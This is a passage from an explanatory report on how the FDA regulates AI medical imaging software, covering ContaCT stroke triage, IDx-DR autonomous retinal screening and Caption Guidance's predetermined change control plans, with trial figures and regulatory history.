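| 5% | 44 | 95 | 6 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 88 | 90 | 12 | 49% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 264 | 70 | 36 | 79% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 440 | 50 | 60 | 90% | 11.8% |

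A British hospital's results with a similar product, Brainomix's e-CTA, fit this pattern. *Diagnostic accuracy of decision support software* retrospectively reviewed 300 consecutive CT angiograms, of which 21 (7%) showed a blockage. The software caught 18 of the 21 and raised 34 false alarms, so 35% of its positive results were correct.

This is quite a good ratio for a stroke alert, because a false alert takes a few minutes of a specialist's time, while a true one may save a patient from losing speech or the use of an arm. The mammography software of the early 2000s had a far worse ratio. Still, specialists may start to respond more slowly if half of their nighttime alerts are false. The FDA's list of risks for ContaCT does not include this risk.

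The last column can mislead. At 10% prevalence, a scan without an alert has only a 1.5% chance of showing a blockage, largely because most scans don't show one. The software still misses 12 of every 100 patients who do have a blockage.

### The special controls

The De Novo decision applied to ContaCT at once, and the FDA wrote the new category into the Code of Federal Regulations on 22 January 2020. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) appeared in the same issue of the Federal Register as the order that moved mammography software into Class II. Every maker of triage software must now meet the special controls that the FDA drew up for ContaCT. In its submission, the maker must:

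- describe the algorithms in detail, including their inputs, outputs and limitations and how they affect patient care;
- describe the test protocols and data, which it must fix in advance, for checking that the triage works;
- show that the triage does work, for instance because doctors review urgent images sooner, with enough cases from important groups of patients and types of equipment;
- report the software's standalone performance;
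- document the software, including an analysis of its hazards and the results of system tests.

The label must describe the patients the software is for, the doctors who should use it and the training they need. It must also cover compatible scanners and imaging protocols, operating instructions, and situations where the software may fail. A summary of the tests must include confidence intervals and separate results for subgroups, such as different stages of disease.

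The FDA tied these controls to five risks: the software may fail to prioritise an urgent scan, its alerts may delay care for other patients, hospitals may use it on the wrong patients or scanners, it may break down or give wrong results, and doctors may use an alert as a diagnosis. The FDA relied on the same two measures against all five, testing before sale and information on the label. The controls do not require a maker to monitor how doctors use the software after sale, which later mattered for the risk that they use alerts as diagnoses.

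### How one device became a category

Viz.ai filed its De Novo request for ContaCT on 29 September 2017, and the FDA answered 137 days later. Makers of new kinds of device once had to apply for 510(k) clearance and be turned down before they could make a De Novo request. Viz.ai used a newer procedure that lets makers file the request directly if they can find no predicate device.

The next company had an easier task because it could use ContaCT as a predicate. The category is also broader than ContaCT. The regulation covers software that notifies clinicians about time-sensitive radiology images, with no mention of strokes, brains or CT scans. The FDA's product page gives the target area as images of the human body.

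Viz.ai itself used the route for Viz ICH, which alerts doctors to bleeding inside the skull. The FDA received the application on 30 December 2019 and cleared the software 79 days later. In April 2020 it cleared CuraCloud's CuraRad-ICH, also for bleeding, and in July 2021 it cleared HALO, from the Dutch company Nico.Lab, in the same category. According to Innolitics, Viz.ai also went back to the FDA for a 510(k) clearance for ContaCT, which it renamed Viz LVO.

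To argue substantial equivalence, a manufacturer compares its product with the predicate and explains each difference. It also provides test results showing that the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate.

The FDA has published a made-up example of such a comparison, for software that screens heart recordings for a "Disease X". The predicate is for patients aged 18 and over and works with two models of recorder. The new product is for patients aged 22 and over and works with four. Its sensitivity is 87% against the predicate's 82%, and its specificity is 83% against 81%. The maker rates each of these differences "similar", and the higher accuracy helps its case. If the products in a real comparison were tested on different patients, a five-point difference may only mean that one test set was easier.

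Once the FDA has cleared the second product, a third maker can cite that one as its predicate instead of the first. This forms a chain in which each product has to resemble only the one before it. The chain might start with an alert for blocked arteries on CT angiograms, move to bleeding on plain CT scans, and then to an urgent finding in the chest. The intended use formally stays the same, because every product notifies doctors about urgent images, but the consequences of a miss and the time within which treatment helps can change a lot.

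Accuracy can also decline along the chain. If the FDA accepted each new product with a sensitivity two points below its predicate's, sensitivity would fall from 88% to 80% in four steps, although no single drop would look alarming. The FDA does not have to accept these drops, and competition pushes makers to improve on the predicate, as in the Disease X example. The special controls also help by requiring every new triage product to supply its own tests rather than rely on ContaCT's. But the controls set no minimum accuracy, so preventing a gradual decline depends on reviewers looking back beyond the latest predicate.

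### What a submission should contain now

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (FDA, 2025), a draft guidance dated 7 January 2025, is the FDA's most detailed account of what it wants from makers of AI devices. It covers all the routes to market and isn't specific to radiology. The draft has no legal force. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the coming 12 months. The draft still shows how the agency thinks about evidence, and ContaCT's test is a useful comparison.

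The maker should say where its training and test images came from, when and how it collected them, and what their limitations are. The test images should generally come from different sites than the training images. Otherwise the software may score well by recognising something other than disease, such as a ruler if one appears in every melanoma image. The FDA also suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for the clinical test, whereas ContaCT had two.

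The draft warns about software that rejects poor images, as ContaCT does. The rejected images may be the difficult ones, so a program that rejects more of them can look more accurate than a competitor with the same algorithm. The FDA recommends reporting how many images the software rejected and recalculating its accuracy as if it had got all of them wrong. For example, if software rejects 10 of the scans from 100 patients with a blockage and catches 88% of the rest, its sensitivity on this stricter count is 79%. Viz.ai's test left out scans with problems such as metal artefacts, missing slices or badly timed dye, and the FDA's summary gives no count of them.

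The **reference standard** is the best available determination of the correct answer, against which the maker scores its software. If it comes from doctors' opinions, the FDA wants to know how many doctors took part, their qualifications, what information they had, how much they disagreed and how the maker resolved the disagreements. The doctors should not see the software's answer before giving their own.

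For software that helps a doctor interpret images, the FDA usually expects a reader study as the main evidence. Standalone tests of the software carry more weight when the doctor's interpretation plays a smaller part. For either kind of study, the maker should write down its method of analysis and its targets before starting, and keep the test images away from the people who build the model.

The FDA also wants makers to compare the confidence interval, not just the point estimate, with the target. ContaCT's sensitivity was 87.8%, with a lower confidence limit of 81.2%. It would have met a target of 80% but failed a target of 85%, because the data could not rule out a true sensitivity below 85%.

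Good average results can hide poor results for some patients, so the maker should break down its results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, type of disease, hospital, brand of scanner and other factors. It need not include enough patients to prove anything about a subgroup unless it makes a specific claim about that subgroup. This is practical, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty. For example, if 15 patients with a blockage had their scans on one brand of machine and the software caught 13 of them, its sensitivity on that brand would be 87%, with a confidence interval from about 60% to 98%.

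The draft also encourages makers to plan how they will detect a decline in accuracy after sale, for instance when a hospital's scanners or mix of patients change. For a 510(k), the FDA generally doesn't require such a plan unless the special controls for the category do, and those for triage software don't. The FDA asked for comments on whether the proposed documentation would be adequate for newer technology such as generative AI. Taylor reported that separate draft guidance on that subject is on the agency's priority list.

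### The FDA's warning in 2022

On 11 April 2022 the FDA sent health care providers a letter about stroke-alert products, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022). Information from actual use suggested that some doctors did not know what the software was for. The letter warned that relying on it for diagnosis could lead to missed or delayed diagnoses, and so to injury or death. It did not single out a product or report how many patients had been harmed.

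In the letter, the FDA mainly warned that a patient may have a blockage even when the software sends no alert. A doctor who is reassured by the lack of an alert is using triage software as a test for stroke, and that test would miss about one blockage in eight if it performed as ContaCT did in 2018. The FDA also told doctors to find out which arteries their product covers, because makers may not have designed or tested it for all of them. The software may not flag a clot in an artery it doesn't cover, even if the clot is clear on the scan.

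This was the fifth risk on the FDA's 2018 list, and the letter weakens the earlier reasoning that a missed blockage adds no risk. That reasoning holds only if doctors who receive no alert aren't influenced by its absence. Mammography software had a similar problem, because some radiologists took the absence of a mark as a sign that the breast was healthy. In stroke, delay causes damage within minutes, and there is no later screening round in which the doctor could catch the missed blockage.

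The FDA's response was mild. It reminded doctors that a physician must still interpret every scan, encouraged them to report problems, and said it was working with the makers to ensure users understood the products. It did not announce a recall or new special controls. It conceded that performance in clinics may not match the data that makers submit before sale, and said it was continuing to evaluate how imaging AI performs in practice. In July 2023 the agency updated the letter to include a newly published study of several stroke-alert products in everyday use, and left its recommendations unchanged.

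## IDx-DR: software that gives a diagnosis without a doctor reading the image

IDx-DR analyses photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and decides whether a person with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist. No doctor has to look at the photographs. With ContaCT, a radiologist still reads every scan, which is why the FDA put that software in a light category. The FDA granted IDx-DR's De Novo request on 11 April 2018, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. Its maker, IDx of Coralville, Iowa, has since become Digital Diagnostics and sells the product as LumineticsCore.

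IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's small blood vessels that blinds more than 24,000 Americans each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as doctors recommend (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). IDx designed the software so that primary care clinics could do the exam during a visit.

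### From photograph to result

An operator on the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each eye with a specified camera, the Topcon NW400, and sends them to a server. One algorithm there checks the focus, the exposure and whether the pictures show the right part of the retina. If the pictures aren't good enough, the operator gets advice and tries again. In the trial, operators who failed three times widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and had up to three more attempts.

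A second algorithm then looks for disease. It has separate detectors for the main kinds of damage, including tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Most of the detectors are neural networks, which the developers trained on over a million small patches of retinal images. A further program combines their findings into one result for the patient within seconds. The clinic gets one of three results:

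- **More than mild retinopathy detected.** The clinic should refer the patient to an eye care professional.
- **More than mild retinopathy not detected.** The patient should have another screening in 12 months.
- **Insufficient image quality.** The clinic should test again at once or refer the patient, who may have serious retinopathy or a cataract that clouds the pictures.

The threshold is "more than mild" because eye specialists recommend only yearly checks for people with no retinopathy or a mild form. Patients with more severe retinopathy, or with swelling at the centre of the retina, need closer follow-up or treatment.

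### Why IDx had to prove more

IDx could not run a reader study, the main evidence for most detection software, because no doctor reads the images its product analyzes. Any mistake the software makes reaches the patient directly, and most primary care doctors could not catch it by looking at the photographs themselves. The staff who take the photographs may also never have photographed an eye. IDx therefore tested the staff, the camera and the software together, on patients it enrolled for the study in ordinary clinics. Viz.ai had needed only stored scans and phone records for ContaCT.

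The FDA still placed IDx-DR in Class II. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the agency's decision summary, gives two reasons why a missed case was an acceptable risk. The first is that retinopathy progresses slowly, so the next screening may catch it, but this holds only if the patient comes back in a year. The second is that patients should keep seeing an eye care professional as usual, who would find some of the missed cases. This reason is rather weak, because the product exists for people who skip those visits, and a negative result may give them another reason to skip.

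### The trial and its reference standard

Between January and July 2017, ten primary care sites enrolled 900 adults with diabetes who had no symptoms and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. IDx paid for the study, and the FDA advised on its design. A contractor held the software so that IDx could not change it or see the results during the trial.

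After the software had produced its result, a professional photographer used another camera to take pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina and included a scan of its thickness. Three graders at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has long graded images for trials of eye treatments, scored the photographs without knowing the software's result, and the majority determined the final score.

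This is a demanding reference standard. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases when judged against the same grading scale. These results suggest that a sensitivity in the high 80s is good on this scale, but they don't prove that the software is better than an ophthalmologist, because the studies involved different patients.

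The trial also needed enough people with retinopathy, so partway through, the sites began to seek out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, who are more likely to have it. These recruits made up 319 of the 819 participants the researchers could fully analyse, and 101 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy.

### What the trial found

| Measure | Target | Simple count | Main figure in the published paper (95% confidence interval) |
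|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 87.2% (81.8–91.2) |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 556 of 621 (89.5%) | 90.7% (88.3–92.7) |
| Patients with usable images | none stated | 819 of 852 (96.1%) | 96.1% (94.6–97.3) |

The FDA's summary gives the simple counts first, while the paper gives figures from a statistical model first. For specificity, the model corrects for the recruits with high blood sugar, who had more false alarms. The simple and corrected specificities imply that the software correctly cleared about 87% of these recruits who didn't have the disease and about 91% of the other participants without it. The FDA describes the 87.2% sensitivity as corrected in the same way, but Abràmoff and colleagues had planned no such correction. Their method, a standard adjustment for small samples, has the same effect here as adding half a patient to each outcome, which gives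 173.5 ÷ 199, or 87.2%.

The difference between the two sets of figures is too small to matter. Abràmoff and colleagues say that the software exceeded the 85% target for sensitivity, but the confidence interval extends down to 81.8%, so the true value could be below 85%. The trial formally tested whether sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%. The researchers used 85% and 82.5%, the values they hoped to see, to plan the size of the trial. The lower end of the confidence interval for specificity is still above 82.5%, but sensitivity would fail the stricter comparison that the FDA recommended in its 2025 draft guidance.

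The two accounts also differ on the 73 people who completed the trial but had no usable comparison. According to the paper, 40 lacked a reference grade and 33 had images that the software rejected. The FDA's summary gives these numbers in one place and 35 and 38 in another, but the 96.1% it reports matches only the paper's count. Abràmoff and colleagues also calculated a worst case, assuming that every missing reference grade would have differed from the software's result. Sensitivity then fell to 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%, just above the 75% the trial had to beat.

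Of the 33 people with rejected images, 10 had more than mild retinopathy. If clinics refer everyone whose images are rejected, as the label recommends, the rejections don't cause missed cases, but the other 23 people would make an unnecessary trip to the eye doctor. Counting all 33 as referrals would give a sensitivity of 88% (183 of 208) and a specificity of 86% (556 of 644).

The software missed 25 cases, but few of them were dangerous in the short term. It caught 37 of the 38 that threatened the patient's sight, including all 16 of the most advanced type. This supports the FDA's argument that a later screening could catch many of the misses.

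In the trial, 73% of the people the software flagged had the disease, and 96% of those it cleared did not. About a quarter of the participants had the disease. In a clinic where only one patient in ten has it, about half the referrals would be correct, much as with ContaCT's alerts. A false alarm does little harm because it leads to an eye exam the patient was already due to have.

A nearly identical version of the software had 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test on stored images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop of about ten points to a tougher reference standard, pictures taken by beginners, and a less selected group of patients. If the FDA had accepted the laboratory result, doctors would have expected the software to miss 3 cases in 100 instead of 13.

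### The new category's special controls

The De Novo decision created a category called retinal diagnostic software devices, which the FDA added to the Code of Federal Regulations in January 2022. The eCFR lists what every maker in the category must provide:

- documentation of the algorithms, the effect of the camera on performance, cybersecurity, and how the product handles failures;
- clinical data on sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values under the expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals;
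- clinical data on how much the results vary between operators and between cameras;
- a training programme in taking good images, and a test of whether the training works;
- a protocol that defines how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness;
- a label that summarises the clinical tests, explains how to get good images, and warns that the device gives only a screening diagnosis, does not treat the disease, must not be used to look for other conditions, and makes follow-up care critical.

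IDx met the requirement on variation with a small extra study. Three operators photographed 24 people ten times each, using two cameras. The software gave the same answer all ten times for 23 of the people and nine of the ten times for the other.

The controls on training and operators go well beyond those for triage software, whose makers only have to describe the required training on the label. But the controls, like the radiology rules, set no minimum accuracy. The category covers only prescription devices, so a company could not use it to sell a retinal test directly to patients.

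### Later versions and rivals

The regulation describes these products as using "an adaptive algorithm", which is confusing because IDx locked its software before the trial and the FDA authorised it in that form. IDx gave the FDA a protocol that specifies which later changes are big enough to need a new 510(k).

The FDA cleared an updated version in June 2021. According to Innolitics, the changes included on-screen instructions, a training mode and a dark display, and the manufacturer provided no new clinical data. A year later the FDA cleared version 2.3, which had a new algorithm for judging image quality. The manufacturer ran this version on the stored photographs from the 2017 trial. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* gives the results.

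| Measure | Version in the 2017 trial | Version 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a result from their first photographs | 533 of 850 (62.7%) | 552 of 850 (64.9%) |
| Patients with a result after all attempts | 819 of 850 (96.4%) | 809 of 850 (95.2%) |
| Sensitivity among patients with a result | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 171 of 195 (87.7%) |
| Specificity among patients with a result | 556 of 621 (89.5%) | 553 of 614 (90.1%) |
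| Sensitivity if every rejected patient counts as an error | 173 of 203 (85.2%) | 171 of 203 (84.2%) |

The new version's calculated sensitivity is slightly higher, but it found two fewer people with the disease. It also rejected the images of three more people with the disease, and the usual calculation leaves out patients whose images are rejected. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the new version gave more patients a result from their first photographs. Still, the example shows why the FDA now asks makers to report accuracy with rejected images counted as errors.

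The FDA cleared the first rival, EyeArt from the California company Eyenuk, in August 2020. According to Innolitics' *EyeArt*, Eyenuk had planned its trial for a De Novo request because no predicate existed when the trial began. The FDA authorized IDx-DR first, so Eyenuk could file a 510(k) with IDx-DR as its predicate. Eyenuk still needed clinical evidence, and it submitted results from 655 people at 11 sites. Sensitivity for more than mild retinopathy ranged from 92.9% to 100% across patient groups, and specificity ranged from 85.2% to 92.0%.

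By July 2026 the FDA had authorised eight submissions for diabetic retinopathy detection devices from four makers, according to Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device*. AEYE Health's AEYE-DS joined the category in 2022 and in 2024 became the first of these products cleared for use with a handheld camera. The company reported sensitivity of 92% to 93% and results for more than 99% of patients, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA clears AI device for portable diabetic retinopathy screening*. The newest product, iHealthScreen's iPredict-DR, requires at most half an hour of self-training and also has IDx-DR as its predicate, according to the FDA (2026).

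A chain of predicates, in which each new device is compared with the one before it, can allow accuracy to decline gradually. This category has so far avoided that decline because Eyenuk and iHealthScreen each compared their product directly with a version of IDx-DR.

### Access, liability and missed findings

The argument for autonomous software is that it can reach people who never get an eye exam. Suppose 1,000 adults have diabetes and 100 of them have more than mild retinopathy. If half of the adults see an eye doctor, even perfect doctors would find only about 50 cases. Software with a sensitivity of 87% that screened everyone during a primary care visit would find 87. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that autonomous AI raised the share who completed screening to 100% in ACCESS, a randomised trial in young people with diabetes. However, IDx-DR is authorised only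 for adults, and screening saves sight only if patients with positive results go on to treatment.

Cost and equipment also limit access, because the FDA clears each product for particular cameras. Digital Diagnostics has tested a version called LumineticsGo at eight primary care sites, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. LumineticsGo uses a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye, and it was not among the eight authorised submissions.

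One objection to IDx-DR is that it makes liability less clear. When a radiologist misses a tumour, the patient knows whom to hold responsible, but a family doctor who relies on IDx-DR never judged the image. The maker has responded by accepting liability in its contracts, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls "an innovative but exceptional arrangement". Such a contract settles whether the clinic or the company pays, but it doesn't by itself stop a patient from suing the clinic, and its value depends on the company's ability to pay.

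The other objection is that an eye doctor would notice more than retinopathy. In the 2017 trial, 11 participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged only five. It also failed to flag 13 of 26 people with deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration, another cause of blindness. In all, about 2% of participants had one of these signs and got a negative result. Abràmoff and colleagues reply that early detection has proven benefits for retinopathy but not for these other diseases, and that they did not design the trial to measure them. The label warns that IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma.

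IDx-DR tests for only one disease, and how much that matters depends on what the patient would otherwise have done. Someone who never sees an eye doctor loses nothing by using it, but someone who stops going because of a negative result gives up a full exam. The trial could not measure how often patients stop going, because every participant also had the expert photographs.

### Radiology still requires a doctor

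As of early December 2026, no radiology software appears to have FDA authorisation to report findings without a physician reading the image. The four main categories of radiology software all leave the reading to a doctor, so a company whose software did the reading itself would probably need a new category, as IDx did.

Some companies are moving closer. In June 2026 the FDA gave a breakthrough designation to Aidoc's First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Harrison.ai announced one for its report-drafting software in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation brings closer contact with the agency and faster review, but not permission to sell. Both products write drafts and leave the final report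 to a radiologist.

Europe has gone further. In September 2026 the German company Vara obtained certification for software that reports normal breast screening exams in 32 European countries without a radiologist directly reviewing them (Blake, 2026, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*). Breast screening resembles IDx-DR's task because both address one main question about people without symptoms. A chest X-ray or an abdominal CT scan is harder to hand over entirely to software, because the radiologist is expected to notice anything important. A maker would have to test its software on a long list of diseases, many too rare to appear often in a trial of 900 people.

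## Caption Guidance: an early plan for updating a cleared algorithm

AI companies can often improve a neural network by training it on more images, so they rarely want to stop at the version of a device that the FDA reviewed. Caption Guidance helps a nurse take ultrasound images of the heart. When the FDA authorised it in February 2020, the agency also authorised a plan for changing its algorithms later without a new submission each time.

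### When a software change needs a new submission

Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), a company must submit a new 510(k) if it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. The rule applies to devices that reached the market through De Novo as well as through 510(k). The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) recommends that makers ask these questions about each change:

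- Does it only strengthen cybersecurity? If so, the maker probably doesn't need a new 510(k).
- Does it only bring the software back to the specification that the FDA last cleared? If so, the maker probably doesn't need one either.
- Does it create a risk of serious harm that the cleared version doesn't already control, or alter a safeguard against serious harm? If so, the maker probably needs a new 510(k).
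- Could it significantly affect how well the device does its medical job? Again, the maker probably needs a new 510(k).

The guidance includes dozens of invented examples, some of which are in the table.

| Change | New 510(k)? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Close a security hole | No | Nothing else changes |
| Show four images at a time instead of two from a camera that the patient swallows | No | The images are as good as before |
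| Speed up a laboratory analyser by 5% by moving samples faster | No | The test itself is the same |
| Speed up a laboratory analyser by 20% by shortening the chemical reaction | Yes | The results could change |
| Add a new measurement to a brain-wave monitor | Yes | An error in it could lead to a misdiagnosis |
| Improve the detection of dangerous heart rhythms in intensive care | Yes | Sensitivity and specificity change |

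If a maker decides that a change doesn't need a new submission, it records its reasoning and keeps it on file. The FDA treats a significant effect as a reason for review, whether the change improves the device or adds risk. If a change could have such an effect, the maker must file even when test results are good. A maker can't avoid review by dividing a large change into small ones, because it must compare each new version with the last one the FDA reviewed. If a nodule program gains one point of sensitivity with each release, the fifth release is five points more sensitive than the cleared version.

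These rules are awkward for software that learns. Retraining a neural network usually changes its sensitivity and specificity, so most worthwhile retraining would need a new 510(k). If each review took the FDA's target of 90 days, a company that retrained its model every month would have about three versions under review at once. An algorithm that learned from each day's scans would have changed before the FDA began its review.

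The rules are justified, though, because retraining can make an algorithm worse for some patients even if its average accuracy improves, and the maker may not notice. It is hard to catch such cases without fully reviewing every update.

### The 2019 proposal

On 2 April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper on updating cleared algorithms. Until then, it had typically authorised only locked algorithms. The paper treats locked algorithms and adaptive ones, which keep learning in use, as two ends of a range. Many products could fall in between if their makers collect new data, retrain and test the model, and release another locked version every few months.

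The paper distinguishes changes to performance, to inputs and to intended use. The maker of the nodule program might improve its sensitivity, adapt it to another brand of X-ray machine, or start selling it to diagnose cancer rather than to point out nodules. The first two kinds of change are easier to agree on in advance because the program still does the same job.

The FDA proposed that a maker could describe the changes it expected to make when it first applied, along with its methods for making and testing them. The agency called the description "pre-specifications" and the methods an "algorithm change protocol", and together they formed a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). If the FDA accepted the plan, the maker could release updates that followed it and only had to document them. If experience showed that the plan needed refining, the agency might do a "focused review", according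 to Mulero (2019), in *FDA Proposes Regulatory Framework for AI- and Machine Learning-Driven SaMD*.

The paper set no policy. The FDA asked the public 18 questions and acknowledged that its approach "may require additional statutory authority to implement fully", as Covington's *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software* (2019) reported. In a January 2021 action plan, the agency promised draft guidance on change plans, as well as work on good practice in machine learning, openness towards patients, ways to detect bias, and the monitoring of devices in ordinary use. It issued the draft guidance in April 2023, after it had already authorised change plans for two products from the same company.

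### Helping a nurse scan a heart

An echocardiogram is an ultrasound exam of the heart. The person doing it presses a probe against the chest and must find particular angles, called views, that show the chambers and valves. A small tilt of the probe can spoil the image. Specialists called sonographers take a long time to learn this, and there are too few of them.

During the scan, Caption Guidance uses neural networks to compare the probe's current position with the ideal one for each view. The networks learned from clips that trained sonographers had recorded. Innolitics' *Caption Guidance*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, describes a meter that shows how good the picture is and on-screen instructions for moving the probe. The software records a clip automatically when it rates the picture good enough for diagnosis, and if that never happens it can save the best clip so far. It doesn't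 interpret the images, so a cardiologist or another qualified professional still has to read them.

The maker, which had recently changed its name from Bay Labs to Caption Health, filed its De Novo request on 27 August 2019. The FDA granted it on 7 February 2020, creating a category for software that helps people acquire images. An agency official expected that the category could later include other kinds of imaging, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA recognizes AI-based image acquisition software*.

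### The nurse study

Eight registered nurses without scanning experience each examined 30 patients, 240 in all, using Caption Guidance. They had two days of training, with five to six hours of instruction and practice. A sonographer then scanned the same patients on the same type of machine without the software. Five cardiologists, each without knowing the others' results, judged whether each examination was good enough to answer a series of medical questions. The company had chosen the first four questions in the table as its measures of success.

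| What the cardiologists had to assess | Nurses' examinations that were good enough (confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Size of the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber | 98.8% (96.7–100) |
| How well the left ventricle pumps | 98.8% (96.7–100) |
| Fluid around the heart | 98.8% (96.7–100) |
| Size of the right ventricle | 92.5% (88.1–96.9) |
| How well the right ventricle pumps | 91.3% (85.7–96.8) |
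| Tricuspid valve | 83.3% (77.0–89.7) |
| Size of the inferior vena cava, a large vein | 57.5% (41.5–73.5) |

The four main results met the targets. The questions were basic ones, such as whether there was a significant amount of fluid around the heart, and the cardiologists reached the same conclusion from the nurse's scan and the sonographer's scan in 92.5% to 99.6% of cases. The nurses did less well on individual views, where the share of clips good enough for diagnosis ranged from 92.9% for the easiest view to 59.2% for the hardest.

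The nurses also did less well when the company ran its own AutoEF software on the images. AutoEF estimates the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the left ventricle that the heart pumps out with each beat, and gives no estimate if the images are too poor. It produced an estimate from 85.1% of the sonographers' examinations but only 65.5% of the nurses'. When it produced estimates for both, they differed by about four percentage points on average. So the nurses could answer the basic questions almost every time, but were a weaker substitute for a sonographer when the doctor needed a measurement.

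The study didn't include nurses who had the same training but no software, so it shows that the combination of nurses, training and software worked, but not how much the software contributed. If nobody has measured how much the nurses' images depend on the quality of the instructions, it is hard to predict how an update that made the algorithm slightly worse would affect those images.

### What the plan allowed

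The decision summary describes the change plan in two short paragraphs. Caption Health could improve its algorithms if it followed a protocol meant to keep changes from harming the device's performance. The company would evaluate changes through laboratory testing and "limited, feasibility-level clinical testing" of how well the algorithm predicted the right movement of the probe. It gave the FDA its measures, pass marks and statistical methods, but the summary doesn't include them.

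An update could therefore reach hospitals with much less evidence than the original. The original device's laboratory tests were too small to give statistically significant results for every instruction the software could give, and the FDA relied on them together with the clinical studies. The later tests only had to show that a new version was no worse than one that had already worked for nurses. But a laboratory test can't show whether users understand a new instruction or follow it correctly.

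The FDA also requires every maker in the category to submit a protocol that describes how large a future change could be before it significantly affected safety or effectiveness, as IDx had to do for its retinal software. The maker must also include the measures, pass marks and methods for testing changes within the protocol's scope. The FDA (2025) published the category in the Federal Register in June 2025, more than five years after the category first applied.

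### How the company used it

Caption Health has gone back to the FDA at least three times since the De Novo decision.

| FDA decision | What the company asked for | What it submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2020 | An improved version of the software | Laboratory tests and a usability test with 25 people |
| 18 September 2020 | A changed plan, with the software unchanged | No new clinical data |
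| 15 January 2025 | A broader plan | A description of the tests that future versions must pass |

The first of these submissions came two months after the FDA authorised the plan. According to Innolitics, the new version gave users more instructions, had a better quality meter and automatic capture, and let them set up their own scanning protocols or skip parts of one. The filing doesn't explain why the company didn't use the plan. The plan probably covered improvements to the algorithms but not all the new features users would see. The FDA cleared the new version two days after receiving the application.

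The September 2020 submission changed only the plan. Under the plan, Caption Health would train, tune and lock every new algorithm before release, and the software could not keep learning in the field, Innolitics reports. The plan speeds up the release of locked versions, which puts it in the middle of the range from locked to adaptive algorithms that the FDA had described in 2019.

The 2025 plan, for software now called Cardiac Guidance, covers much more. The company may retrain its core algorithms, add views, give new kinds of instruction (such as how the patient should breathe), and support other screen sizes, including those of mobile devices. But the plan also requires stricter tests, which fix much of the weakness in the 2020 plan. According to the FDA document, it adds a test with non-expert users and a usability test, both missing from the earlier plan. The user test must show that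 a modified version is equivalent to the original on clinical measures set in advance.

The filings do not mention any update that the company released under its plan. Such an update would not need a filing, so the public would have to look for it in the product's labelling or in notices to customers. It is therefore unclear how much work the plan has saved, but the company did go through 510(k) review twice to change the plan itself.

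In its 2025 letter, the FDA warned that the company would need a new 510(k) for any departure from its plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Failing to submit one, the FDA wrote, would make the device adulterated and misbranded under federal law.

### Congress gives change plans a legal basis

On 29 December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, removing the doubt that the FDA had raised in 2019. The section, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, applies to any device, with or without AI. A maker can change a cleared device without a new 510(k), or a device with premarket approval without a supplement to its application, if the change is consistent with a plan that the FDA has accepted.

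For a cleared device, the FDA may accept a plan only under two conditions:

- The device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A company can't win clearance for a weak product by promising to improve it.
- The device would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes. Substantial equivalence requires the same intended use, so a plan can't turn a program that marks nodules into one that diagnoses cancer, even though section 515C never mentions intended use.

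Congress also allows the FDA to require that the plan include labelling, performance requirements, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended after a change.

Congress also required competitors who use a changed device as a predicate to compare their product with the version that the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan. Suppose the FDA clears a nodule program with a sensitivity of 85%, and the maker raises this to 92% through updates under its plan. A rival with 86% can still claim equivalence, because it has to match only the original. If the updates had instead lowered the sensitivity to 81%, a rival with 81% couldn't use the updated version as its predicate. Because versions that the FDA never reviewed can't serve as predicates, unreviewed updates can't cause accuracy to decline from one predicate to the next.

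### A category for measuring software with a change plan

The FDA has also created a category, 21 CFR 892.2055, for software that uses machine learning to take measurements from radiology images and has an established plan for modifications. The category originated with Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction, a later version of the AutoEF software from the nurse study.

The FDA had already cleared this version without a plan. Caption Health filed a De Novo request on 28 September 2022 for the same software with a plan added, according to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software*. The company did no new performance testing. The FDA granted the request on 24 February 2023, and the category has applied since then. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026)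 added the category to the Code of Federal Regulations on 17 June 2026.

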